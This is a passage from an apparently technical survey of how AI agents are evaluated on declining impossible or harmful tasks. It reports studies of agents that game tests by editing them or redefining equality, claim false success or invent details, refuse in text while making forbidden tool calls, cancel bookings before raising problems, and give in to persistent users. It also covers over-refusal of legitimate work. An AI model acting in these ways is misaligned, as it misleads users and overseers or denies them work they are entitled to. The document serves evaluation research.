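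This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by adding unsolvable tasks to the RL training. The reward also can't be the whole cause, because Qwen already answered nearly 88% of the unsolvable tasks before this training.

### Adding refusals to the training examples

For SFT, there is a direct test. The original training examples, all successful runs, contained no refusals. Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the examples with altered ones, a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning (PAFT). It makes three kinds of change:

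- Recoverable errors: a tool returns an unexpected message, and the example continues with a corrected call.
- Unsolvable tasks: a tool returns a fatal error with no alternative, and the example ends with a refusal.
- Renamed tools: the names and descriptions of the tools change, but their functions stay the same.

They also trained agents with only one kind of change. The next table gives the results after 800 steps for fatal errors and for tool redirection, where the error message names a substitute.

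| Altered examples | RR after a fatal error | Change in accuracy under tool redirection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | −45.3 |
| Recoverable errors only | 1.7% | −3.2 |
| Unsolvable tasks only | 99.2% | −36.5 |
| Renamed tools only | 2.1% | −34.2 |
| All three | 99.6% | −5.3 |

Training an agent to recover from errors and training it to refuse each did little for the other skill. The agent trained only on unsolvable tasks had almost the same RR as the agent trained on all three kinds of change, but it did far worse when a substitute was available. It may have refused in those cases too, or it may have invented answers, but the published figures don't distinguish the two.

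The result also covers only a narrow kind of boundary awareness. The unsolvable examples in both training and testing contain fatal errors, and Lv and colleagues don't report PAFT's results for requests with a missing fact. The agent may therefore have learned to refuse after a certain kind of error message without learning to check whether a task is possible.

Adding more altered examples to the training data didn't always improve RR, which was 90.4% when they made up 20% of the data, 99.6% at 30% and 96.4% at 40%.

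### Why RR needs a second number

An agent can decline or attempt a task, and the task can be solvable or unsolvable, which gives four outcomes.

| Task | Agent declines | Agent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | Correct refusal | Unsupported answer, or calls until it runs out of turns |
| Solvable | Over-refusal | Right or wrong answer |

RR uses only the first row. An agent that refuses every task declines all the unsolvable ones, so its RR is 100% even though it's useless. Its refusal rate on solvable tasks would reveal the problem. Here are four invented agents, each tested on 100 unsolvable and 100 solvable tasks.

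| Agent | RR | Refusal rate on solvable tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Declines nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Declines after any error | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Looks for a spare tool before declining | 90% | 5% | 85 points |

The agent that looks for a spare tool is the best at telling the two kinds of task apart, but two other agents have a higher RR.

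Even a low refusal rate on solvable tasks can produce many mistaken refusals, because most real requests are probably solvable. Suppose 5% of tasks are unsolvable and an agent declines 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Over 1,000 tasks, it declines 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so about two thirds of its refusals are mistakes.

Lv and colleagues don't report how often any agent refused solvable tasks, but their accuracy figures limit how high that rate could be, because a run with a correct answer isn't a refusal. If the PAFT agent's 5.3-point loss under tool redirection is measured from the ordinary SFT agent's 82%, the PAFT agent answered about 77% of those tasks correctly and refused at most about 23%. That rules out blanket refusal, but a 23% refusal rate would still be a serious fault.

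A task is "solvable" here if some sequence of calls leads to the answer, even if a particular agent can't find it. Huang and colleagues reported a Give Up Rate, the share of tasks that an agent abandons after trying. GPT-4o completed 58% of their tasks and gave up on 38%, while Llama 3 8B completed 3.5% and gave up on 2%. If no task was counted as both completed and given up, GPT-4o gave up on about 90% of the tasks it failed, and Llama on about 2%.

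Experts had identified the tools needed for each task, so the tasks were solvable and GPT-4o's refusals count as mistakes in the four-outcome table. A user would still prefer a refusal to one of Llama's failures if that failure was a wrong answer. Evaluators should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately on solvable tasks.

### Testing each task in two versions

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to measure both how often agents attempt tasks that can't be done and how often they decline tasks that can. One task in each pair is possible. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or a contradiction in the request, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent passes the pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

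Always refusing and always acting both score zero. An agent that refuses at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

| Model | Should act: passed | Should decline: passed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

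Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tie on pairs but make opposite mistakes. A score like RR would rank Opus well ahead, while a test of ordinary task completion would rank it last of the three. Across the 17 models, how well a model completed the possible version of a task was almost unrelated to how well it declined the impossible one.

Pass rates depended more on the reason for declining than on whether the agent could have noticed that reason before making a call. The models passed 67% of pairs in which the necessary tool was missing, but only 28% of those in which two sources contradicted each other. On average, they passed about 56% when a critical tool failed and 51% when a parameter was missing, the two categories closest to the OpenAgent tests.

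Some of these failures were on the possible versions of the tasks. When a tool failed, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 correctly declined every task whose possible version they had completed. When parameters were missing, the best rate by the same measure was 76%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So some strong models can already decline reliably after a fatal error, which the ordinary SFT agent in the OpenAgent study almost never did. But these models still tend to fill in missing information.

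Liu, Zhang and colleagues checked the agent's actions as well as its words. They looked for calls that would change something, such as cancelling a booking, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the final message was a refusal. In the versions that called for declining, the results were:

| Action and message | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and declined | 59.9% |
| Held back but didn't decline | 17.8% |
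| Went ahead and didn't decline | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

Tasks that only ask for information contain no action to hold back from, so the message alone decides those. (GPT-5.4 was also one of the 17 models, and each model attempted each task only once.)

The failures in the last row are the fewest but probably the most harmful. In one request, the user asked to cancel a flight and rebook, but gave contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Evaluators who read only the final message might count such a run as a good refusal, even though the user has lost the original seat.

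In tasks where the reason for declining emerged only during the run, 74% of the failures came after that reason had appeared in a tool's result. Similarly, in the OpenAgent failures, both agents received the error message and answered anyway.

### When none of the tools fits

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) includes a simpler test. In its irrelevance category, none of the available tools suits the request, and the model passes if it doesn't call one. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which uses the benchmark, the model can either explain that no function applies or just reply without a call. A made-up answer without a tool call therefore passes.

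*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) has 3,652 questions that a model can't answer without a tool. For each one, the model chooses among calling a tool, asking for a missing detail, admitting that it can't answer, and answering directly, which is always wrong. Questions that the available tool can't answer are still on the same subject as the tool, which makes them harder. For example, a model with a database of student records might get a question about grades that the database can't answer.

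BFCL irrelevance and When2Call can rank models very differently. xLAM 7B, a model specialised in calling tools, had the best score in the comparison on BFCL irrelevance (79.8%) and the worst accuracy on When2Call (42.7%). It was good at not calling a tool but not at choosing what to do instead. When2Call also includes questions where a call is correct, which account for part of the gap.

Ross and colleagues then trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model on similar questions. They trained one to imitate correct responses and the other through preference training, which teaches a model to favour a correct response over an incorrect one.

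| Training | When2Call accuracy | BFCL: no suitable tool | BFCL: correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-use examples | 49.1% | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| Copying correct responses | 68.2% | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| Preference training | 70.0% | 78.1% | 62.5% |

The last column is the check that RR lacks. Copying correct responses made the model better at holding back but worse at calling tools when it should. Preference training more than doubled the score for holding back without that cost. (A four-billion-parameter model still lost about four points on correct calls with preference training.)

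When2Call's published results are for older models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so they aren't evidence about current ones. BFCL is still in use. Its fourth version has 240 original irrelevance questions and 884 contributed by users, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4* page. It also has multi-turn conversations in which the model has to ask for a missing parameter, as *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) describes.

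The original questions have become fairly easy. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), three fine-tuned models wrongly called a tool on 17, 11 and 6 of the 240 original questions. In these cases, the offered tool usually looked related to the request. For example, one model called `lawsuit_search` when asked to find out about traffic laws in Texas.

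The irrelevance category makes up 10% of BFCL's overall score, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL* tracker. A model that never calls a tool would therefore get about 10 points out of 100. In October 2026, the lowest score among the tracker's 56 entries was 7.2.

### Agents that do nothing

An agent that does nothing can also score well on other benchmarks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o.

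*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent by comparing the database at the end of a task with the correct one. In some of the airline tasks, the user asks for something the airline doesn't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct database is the original one. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks, even though it hasn't looked up the ticket or read the rules.

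On 50 of the airline tasks, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5, 20% for o3 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. If an empty response passes 19 of the 50 (38%), the last three models did worse than an agent that does nothing, and GPT-5, which passed 15, must have failed at least four tasks that such an agent passes. GPT-5 presumably made changes that it should have refused to make. It may also have completed bookings that a passive agent couldn't, so its lower score doesn't make it less useful.

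The problem is much smaller in τ-bench's retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of 115. τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, still has many tasks in which the agent should refuse, according to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), so a do-nothing score is worth reporting for it.

Some newer benchmarks report a baseline score for a passive agent. In MultiVerse, an agent that gives one fixed reply and makes no tool calls passes none of the 397 tasks. AgentAbstain also guards against passive agents by not counting a silent stop as declining. Designers who want to keep impossible tasks like those in τ-bench could require the agent to look up the relevant record and tell the user why the request isn't possible.

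### Coding tasks that only cheating can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made programming tasks impossible by changing their tests to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. An agent that passes the tests has therefore cheated. Some agents edited the tests, and others redefined equality in the program so that every comparison returned true.

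GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the software-repair tasks with contradictory tests, and on 76% of the tasks where researchers had changed a single expected value in the tests. An agent with a much lower cheating rate isn't necessarily better at recognising impossible tasks, because it may have kept trying and failed. An agent that submits nothing has a cheating rate of zero, so evaluators also need to report the agent's success on the original tasks.

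Giving agents a way to refuse a task greatly reduced cheating by some models. Normally, the agent had to use a fixed number of turns, with feedback after each failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let it end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, so the agents weren't flagging everything.

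The instructions also mattered. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one prompt and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any flaw. A low RR may therefore result from instructions that ask for an answer and never mention refusing. The OpenAgent instructions explain how to format an answer but not how to decline, so a clearer prompt might prevent some of the failures.

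*ImpossibleBench* was accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Its published results are for GPT-5 and other models from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

### When a search tool reports a failure

Search tools usually return their closest matches even when none contains the answer, so the agent gets no sign that the search has failed. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do if the tool reports the failure instead. They removed the passages containing the answers to 557 questions from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For these questions, the tool either returned irrelevant passages as usual or replied that it had found no reliable results and that the collection might lack the information.

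The next table gives the averages over the two sets of questions they used. Abstaining means replying "unknown" or something similar.

| Agent | Abstained: ordinary search | Abstained: search reports failure | Wrong: search reports failure | Right from memory: search reports failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 26% | 11% |
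| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 40% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 47% | 45% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 94% | 5% |

For the two Qwen models and Haiku together, abstention rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The other three models barely changed. Sonnet and Opus answered from memory, often correctly. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, searched more and then usually reported a finding. In 72% of its wrong runs after a reported failure, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned.

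Training rewarded Search-R1 only for answers that exactly matched the correct one, and never for answering "unknown". Its behaviour therefore fits Lv and colleagues' explanation for their RL agent, although this test didn't compare Search-R1 with the same model before training.

Sonnet and Opus sometimes knew the answer to a question when the search results didn't contain it, so such questions aren't always unsolvable and a low abstention rate isn't always a fault. But both models also gave wrong answers at least 40% of the time. Telling them in the system prompt to reply "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence worked better than having the tool report the failure. Their average abstention rate was 17.3% with the instruction and 3.2% with the tool's report.

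The wording of the tool's message mattered most for Haiku. When the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", Haiku abstained 81% of the time instead of 57%. A low-confidence warning placed above the usual passages had almost no effect. Like the results with guidance in Woo and colleagues' tests, the 81% figure partly measures whether the model follows advice.

These results assume a search tool that always reports correctly whether it has failed. Real detectors miss some failures and report others that did not happen. Chandradevan and colleagues used a language model to reject passages it classified as irrelevant. On the two sets of questions, the tool reported failure at least once in 61% and 71% of the runs where no answer was available, but also in 28% and 36% of the runs where one was. An agent that follows such reports will decline many questions it could have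 answered, and its RR will not count those mistakes.

### Reporting what failed

An agent that can't complete a task can still help by explaining what failed and what the user could do next. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed. For example, a file was missing, a test had crashed or the only available data was out of date. The models made no further tool calls, so the evaluation measures only how honestly and usefully they respond.

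The researchers counted two kinds of dishonest response. A false success is a claim that the agent completed something it hadn't. A fabricated detail is a specific fact, such as a figure or quotation, that the agent couldn't have known. They also recorded whether the response was useful and whether the agent refused more than it needed to, because an agent could avoid both kinds of dishonesty by refusing everything.

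| Instructions | False success | Fabricated detail | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in status, evidence, limitation and next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The last set of instructions makes the agent list its evidence next to its claim of success. With these instructions, false success rates fell to 2% or less for all six models. The request to disclose limits worked less evenly, cutting Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 34% to 3% but Nemotron Super 3's only from 26.5% to 20.5%.

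False successes were concentrated in two kinds of request. Among the first three models tested, the rate was close to zero when requests were neutral, were urgent or suggested an expected answer, but it reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. Those demands made up a fifth of the tasks, so they account for about 17 percentage points of the three models' overall rate of 28.5%. Most of the rest came from requests to hide the failure. An agent might therefore be honest in ordinary use and still give in to a user who insists on an answer. But each kind of request came with different tasks, so the results don't show how much of the difference was due to the wording.

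People rated all 3,600 responses, but Zhu, Xie and colleagues don't report how often two raters agreed. They also included no tasks in which the tool had worked. An agent that always reported a limitation could score just as well, so the near-perfect scores don't show how often the structured instructions would make an agent deny that a successful call had worked.

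## Declining tasks that should not be done

In safety tests, "refusal rate" usually means the share of harmful requests, such as a request to launder money, that an agent declines. In the OpenAgent study, Refusal Rate (RR) is instead the share of impossible tasks that an agent declines. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as these invented requests show.

| Request | Can the agent do it? | Is it acceptable? | Best response |
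|---|---|---|---|
| Find the distance to a museum | Yes | Yes | Do it |
| Find the distance when the distance tool is broken | No | Yes | Explain that the tool is broken |
| Transfer stolen money | Yes | No | Object |
| Transfer stolen money without a payment tool | No | No | Object |

An agent that stops only when a tool breaks or is missing would have a perfect RR, but it would transfer the stolen money whenever it had a payment tool. The refusal rate on harmful requests instead measures how often an agent declines tasks it could complete.

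### Missing ability or objection

In the last row of the table, an agent might reply "I cannot do that" because it objects or because it has no payment tool. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these two reasons in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They used tasks from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs harmful agent tasks with similar benign ones. Eight open-weight models first answered the requests without any tools, so they could not send emails or move money.

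A language model judged whether each response was a refusal, and a program then searched the text for objections and for statements about missing abilities. When a user asked for help laundering money, Gemma-4-31B replied both that it couldn't assist with illegal activities and that it had no access to email or bank transfers. When a user asked it to write and spread a blog post accusing a company of spying, it didn't object. It said it had no tool for spreading posts, then wrote the post and a plan for promoting it.

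Rodríguez and colleagues don't count a response as a refusal if it mentions only a missing ability. The next table shows how often Gemma-4-31B gave each reason.

| Reason given | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Objection only | 68.9% | 9.6% |
| Missing ability only | 4.2% | 43.3% |
| Both | 25.6% | 23.2% |
| No reason | 0.0% | 0.5% |

This rule lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests only slightly, from 98.7% to 94.5%, but lowers the rate on benign requests from 76.6% to 33.3%. The drop on benign requests comes mostly from responses in which the model truthfully reported that it had no tools. An evaluator who counted every "I cannot" as over-refusal would penalise the model for those responses.

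The method can't classify a refusal that gives no reason, and the two Llama models refused 65% and 71% of the harmful requests without explanation. The judgements of what counts as a refusal are also uncertain. When a second language model checked 40 responses from each model, it agreed with the first on 67.5% to 95% of them.

### Refusing in text but acting with tools

Rodríguez and colleagues then gave the models tools. In one version, they told the models to answer in ordinary prose anyway, and in another, to carry out the request. They counted a run as compliance if the model called one of the tools needed for the harmful task. The table gives refusal rates for four of the eight models.

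| Model | No tools | Tools available, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

Without tools, these models are within four points of each other. With tools, they range from 9.6% to 78%, so the text test reveals almost nothing about which model is safer as an agent. All eight models refused less when told to use tools. (The comparison isn't exact, because a language model judged the text responses and a program checked the tool calls.)

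The models refused less often when tools were available, even though their internal activations still distinguished harmful from benign requests. Similarly, the OpenAgent RL agent acknowledged that the distance tool was unavailable and then gave a distance anyway.

The program around a model can also change how it responds to a harmful request. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both directly and through five scientific agent programs. They counted a request as a failure if any of three attempts produced a harmful answer. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests by itself and 72% inside the DrugAgent program. The newer GPT-6-Luna failed no more often inside any of the five programs than by itself.

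Lee and colleagues also point out that an agent that doesn't refuse a task may still cause no harm, for example because a technical error stops it. Evaluators therefore need to record refusals and harmful results separately.

### Following the same request from text to action

An agent may refuse a request in text but act on the same request when it has tools, and overall refusal rates don't show this. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a version without tools, an ordinary version with tools, and a higher-pressure version with tools. Each of the five models received 384 harmful requests in all three versions.

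Claude Opus 5 judged whether the text responses were refusals. For the tool calls, the researchers wrote 20 fixed rules that flag actions such as retrieving protected patient data or skipping a required approval. They flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of each model's runs on benign requests.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence:

Conditioned divergence = requests refused in text that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in text

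If a model refuses 200 requests in text and makes unsafe calls on 50 of those requests when it has tools, its conditioned divergence is 25%. Requests it didn't refuse in text don't count, so a model can't get a high score by rarely refusing. The next table gives the results for the ordinary version with tools, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Refused in text | Unsafe calls, all requests | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in text |
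|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% | 14% |

Both models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in text. Llama made them on 23% of the requests it had refused and 48% of the others. Qwen made them on more than half of the requests it had refused, only 10 percentage points less than on the others.

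The wording of the requests may explain part of the gap, since the versions with tools name specific tools and the text versions don't mention any. But Rodríguez and colleagues changed only the instructions and tools around the original request and still found a large drop in refusals, so rewording is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Conditioned divergence was also lower when the system prompt included safety reminders than when it was neutral. It fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama. Qwen's fell from 63% but was still 39%. A published figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which system prompt was used.

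An agent can also refuse and act in the same turn. In one run, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to retrieve a patient's full record without submitting an access request. Gemma replied that it couldn't do this, but the same response included a call requesting the record with its protected health information. In another run, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and wouldn't carry it out, but the log contains the call. Gemma may have meant the call as a demonstration, but a live system would probably have run it.

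Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without running them, so their results show what the agents attempted but not what harm the calls would have caused. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 cases in which models refused in text but attempted a forbidden call, even with safety reminders in the prompt. Software that enforced the rules while the agents ran reduced information leaks but had no detectable effect on how often the agents attempted forbidden calls. An evaluator who counted only leaks would wrongly conclude that the agents themselves had become safer.

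### Agents that seldom call tools

Command R 7B has the lowest rate of unsafe calls in Gupta and colleagues' tests only because it rarely called tools in response to harmful requests. It did so on 11% of them, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Qwen3-14B called a tool on 59% of harmful requests, and about 92% of those runs were unsafe.

Command R also called tools on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B. Its low rate of unsafe calls therefore comes partly from using tools less in general. This still protects against misuse, but a developer who changed the prompt to make the agent use tools more often might lose much of that protection.

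The absence of a call doesn't prove that an agent refused. It may have asked a question, answered in prose, or written a call that the program couldn't read. For Command R, the 89% of harmful requests without a call could include all of these cases.

The claim that every call was unsafe also rests on only about 43 cases (11% of 384 requests), so the 95% confidence interval goes down to about 92%. In smaller samples in the paper's appendix, 89% to 96% of Command R's calls were unsafe. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) has an even smaller sample, in which Mistral-7B's responses were harmful after all 23 of its calls, and the confidence interval goes down to 85.7%.

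*Before Retrieval Begins* also covers turns that contain a tool call and no text. It counts them in the total, although they can't contain a written refusal. Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 45 in writing, complies in writing with 15, and makes a tool call with no text on the other 40. Its written refusal rate is 45%. If the evaluator left out those 40 turns, the rate would be 75%, and the agent would look safer because it had acted without writing anything.

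### The AgentHarm scores

AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, as well as whether it refuses. Its main scores are:

| Score | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score | Average completion of harmful tasks, from 0 to 1 | Lower |
| Refusal rate on harmful tasks | Share of harmful tasks with a refusal | Higher |
| Refusal rate on benign tasks | Share of benign tasks with a refusal, which is over-refusal | Lower |
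| Non-refusal harm score | Average harm score over runs without a refusal | Depends on the other scores |
| Benign score | Average completion of benign tasks, with refused tasks scoring 0 | Higher |
| Non-refusal benign score | Average completion of benign tasks over runs without a refusal | Higher |

Each harmful task has its own list of criteria, and an agent gets partial credit for meeting some of them. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a run counts as refused if the agent declines at any point, even after calling tools. An agent that sends three threatening emails and declines to send a fourth could therefore have both a refusal and a harm score above zero.

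A low harm score can also reflect a lack of skill. In a longer test by Rodríguez and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B met every criterion in 5.9% of the runs in which it called a harmful tool, compared with 59.4% for Gemma-4-31B. Llama's average score in those runs was 0.46, and Gemma's was 0.89. Making Llama better at using tools could raise its harm score without making it less likely to refuse.

### A lower harm score from refusals alone

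If agents do no harm in the runs they refuse, the harm score is

Harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × non-refusal harm score

Suppose a developer adds a safety filter to an agent and tests it on 100 harmful tasks and 100 benign ones. When the agent attempts a task, its average completion is the same as before, 0.5 on harmful tasks and 0.8 on benign ones. (These figures are invented.)

| Score | Before | After |
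|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 20% | 80% |
| Non-refusal harm score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harm score | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Benign tasks refused | 5% | 40% |
| Non-refusal benign score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Benign score | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The harm score falls by three quarters because the agent refuses more often. When it attempts a harmful task, it does as much harm as before. This still improves safety, since the agent completes fewer harmful tasks, but the agent now also refuses 40% of legitimate work.

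*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested several defences on AgentHarm. They all tended to increase refusals of benign tasks, and those refusals accounted for much of the drop in the benign score. The paper's combined score is the harmonic mean of the benign score and 1 minus the harm score, so an agent that refuses everything scores 0. In the invented example, the filter lowers the combined score from 0.67 to 0.63, so by this measure the agent is better without the filter. A bank might reasonably disagree, because the formula gives equal weight to preventing harm and completing benign tasks, and the bank may care more about preventing harm.

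In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) present MOSAIC, a method that gives an agent an optional safety check before each action and a tool for refusing. They trained open-weight models to use MOSAIC. They couldn't train GPT-4o, so they gave it only the instructions and the refusal tool.

| Agent | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Non-refusal harm score |
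|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o with MOSAIC | 0.07 | 92% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 74% | 13% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with MOSAIC | 0.09 | 87% | 15% | 0.52 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 | 94% | 43% | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 with MOSAIC | 0.09 | 88% | 19% | 0.63 |

GPT-4o's harm score fell by more than three quarters, but its non-refusal harm score more than doubled. This could happen without GPT-4o becoming more harmful on any task. It still attempted eight of every 100 harmful tasks, with a total harm score of about 5.4 (8 × 0.67). Those eight tasks could have contributed the same 5.4 to the earlier total of 31 for all 100 tasks. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o completes the tasks it still attempts because it doesn't recognise them as harmful.

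The refusal rates of zero before MOSAIC are doubtful. GPT-5 also had a rate of zero, yet it scored 0.68 on benign tasks and 0.11 on harmful ones. The paired tasks differ only in intent, so an agent that attempted them all would probably score about the same on both. Without the refusal tool, GPT-5 and GPT-4o may have declined tasks in ways that were not counted. That would also help explain the rise in GPT-4o's non-refusal harm score, since the earlier average would include uncounted refusals with scores near zero.

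Phi-4's harm score got slightly worse with MOSAIC, but the model got better at telling harmful tasks from benign ones. The gap between its refusal rates for the two kinds of task widened from 51 to 69 points, mainly because it refused fewer benign tasks. Small differences in these results may be noise. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times in the same way, its harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15.

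### What a developer reports

Developers publish safety results in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic compares the model with Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, its coding agent. Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused legitimate ones more often. A single refusal rate covering both kinds of request would have risen without showing how much of the increase was an improvement.

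The card for Claude Mythos 5 defines over-refusal as refusing benign prompts. Anthropic treats safety in agentic tasks separately, and reports that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. That last result is for conversation, so it isn't evidence about how often the model would carry out a harmful task with tools.

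### Whether a refusal lasts

An agent may refuse at first and then comply when the user keeps asking. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models for this in conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. A language model played the user, and the agent's tools could change files, permissions and other records in a simulated workplace.

The post-refusal failure rate is the proportion of runs with an initial refusal in which the agent later carries out the prohibited action. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

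| Model | Post-refusal failure rate | Refused at first | Refused, then failed (all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 76% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 68% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 57% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 31% | 16% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 60% | 20% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused at first in 76% of runs and later failed after 8% of those refusals. Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral failed after 47% to 60% of their refusals, and the other ten models failed after 5% to 43%.

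To interpret an agent's failure rate, readers need to know how often it refused at first. GPT-4o and Haiku abandoned a refusal in about the same share of all runs, 15% and 17%, but Haiku's failure rate is much higher because it refused less often at first. An agent that refused only once and kept to that refusal would have a failure rate of 0%, however much harm it did in its other runs.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Opus refused and then failed in 6% of runs, but Asif and colleagues report elsewhere that it carried out a prohibited action in only 4%, a figure that should include every failure after a refusal. The three GPT-5.6 models have the same problem. Llama-3.3-70B reportedly completed 97% of benign tasks and over-refused 10%, although each run can have only one outcome. These inconsistencies make differences of a few percentage points unreliable, but they are too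 small to explain the gap between Opus and Mistral.

Testing only the first response would miss most cases in which a model carries out a prohibited action. Haiku did so in 12% of single-turn runs and Mistral in 18%, compared with 41% and 58% over full conversations.

An evaluator who reads only an agent's final response would miss many prohibited actions. Asif and colleagues normally decide the outcome of a run from the tool calls, the changes to the simulated workplace and the applicable rules, with help from language models and people in unclear cases. When they used only the final response, they reached the same outcome in 71% of runs and missed 22% of the runs in which the agent had done something prohibited.

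## Reading the four scores together

A careful agent can do worse than a dishonest one on three of the four OpenAgent scores at once. An invented test with ten tasks is enough to produce this result:

- Four tasks have working tools and need two calls each.
- Four tasks start with a tool that has failed for good. A spare exists, and the agent needs two successful calls after the failure to finish.
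- Two tasks depend on a tool that has failed for good and has no spare.

The first eight tasks are solvable. No agent can know in advance that a tool is broken, so every policy below starts each faulty task with one failed call.

- Quit: declines the task at the first error.
- Invent: makes up an answer after the first error.
- Persist: calls the failed tool three times, then switches to the spare, or declines if there is none.
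- Switch: goes to the spare after the first error, or declines if there is none.

| Policy | Accuracy on solvable tasks | TER | AES | ATCL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | 50% | 43% | 1.00 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Invent | 50% | 43% | 1.00 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Persist | 100% | 53% | 0.14 | 3.5 | 100% |
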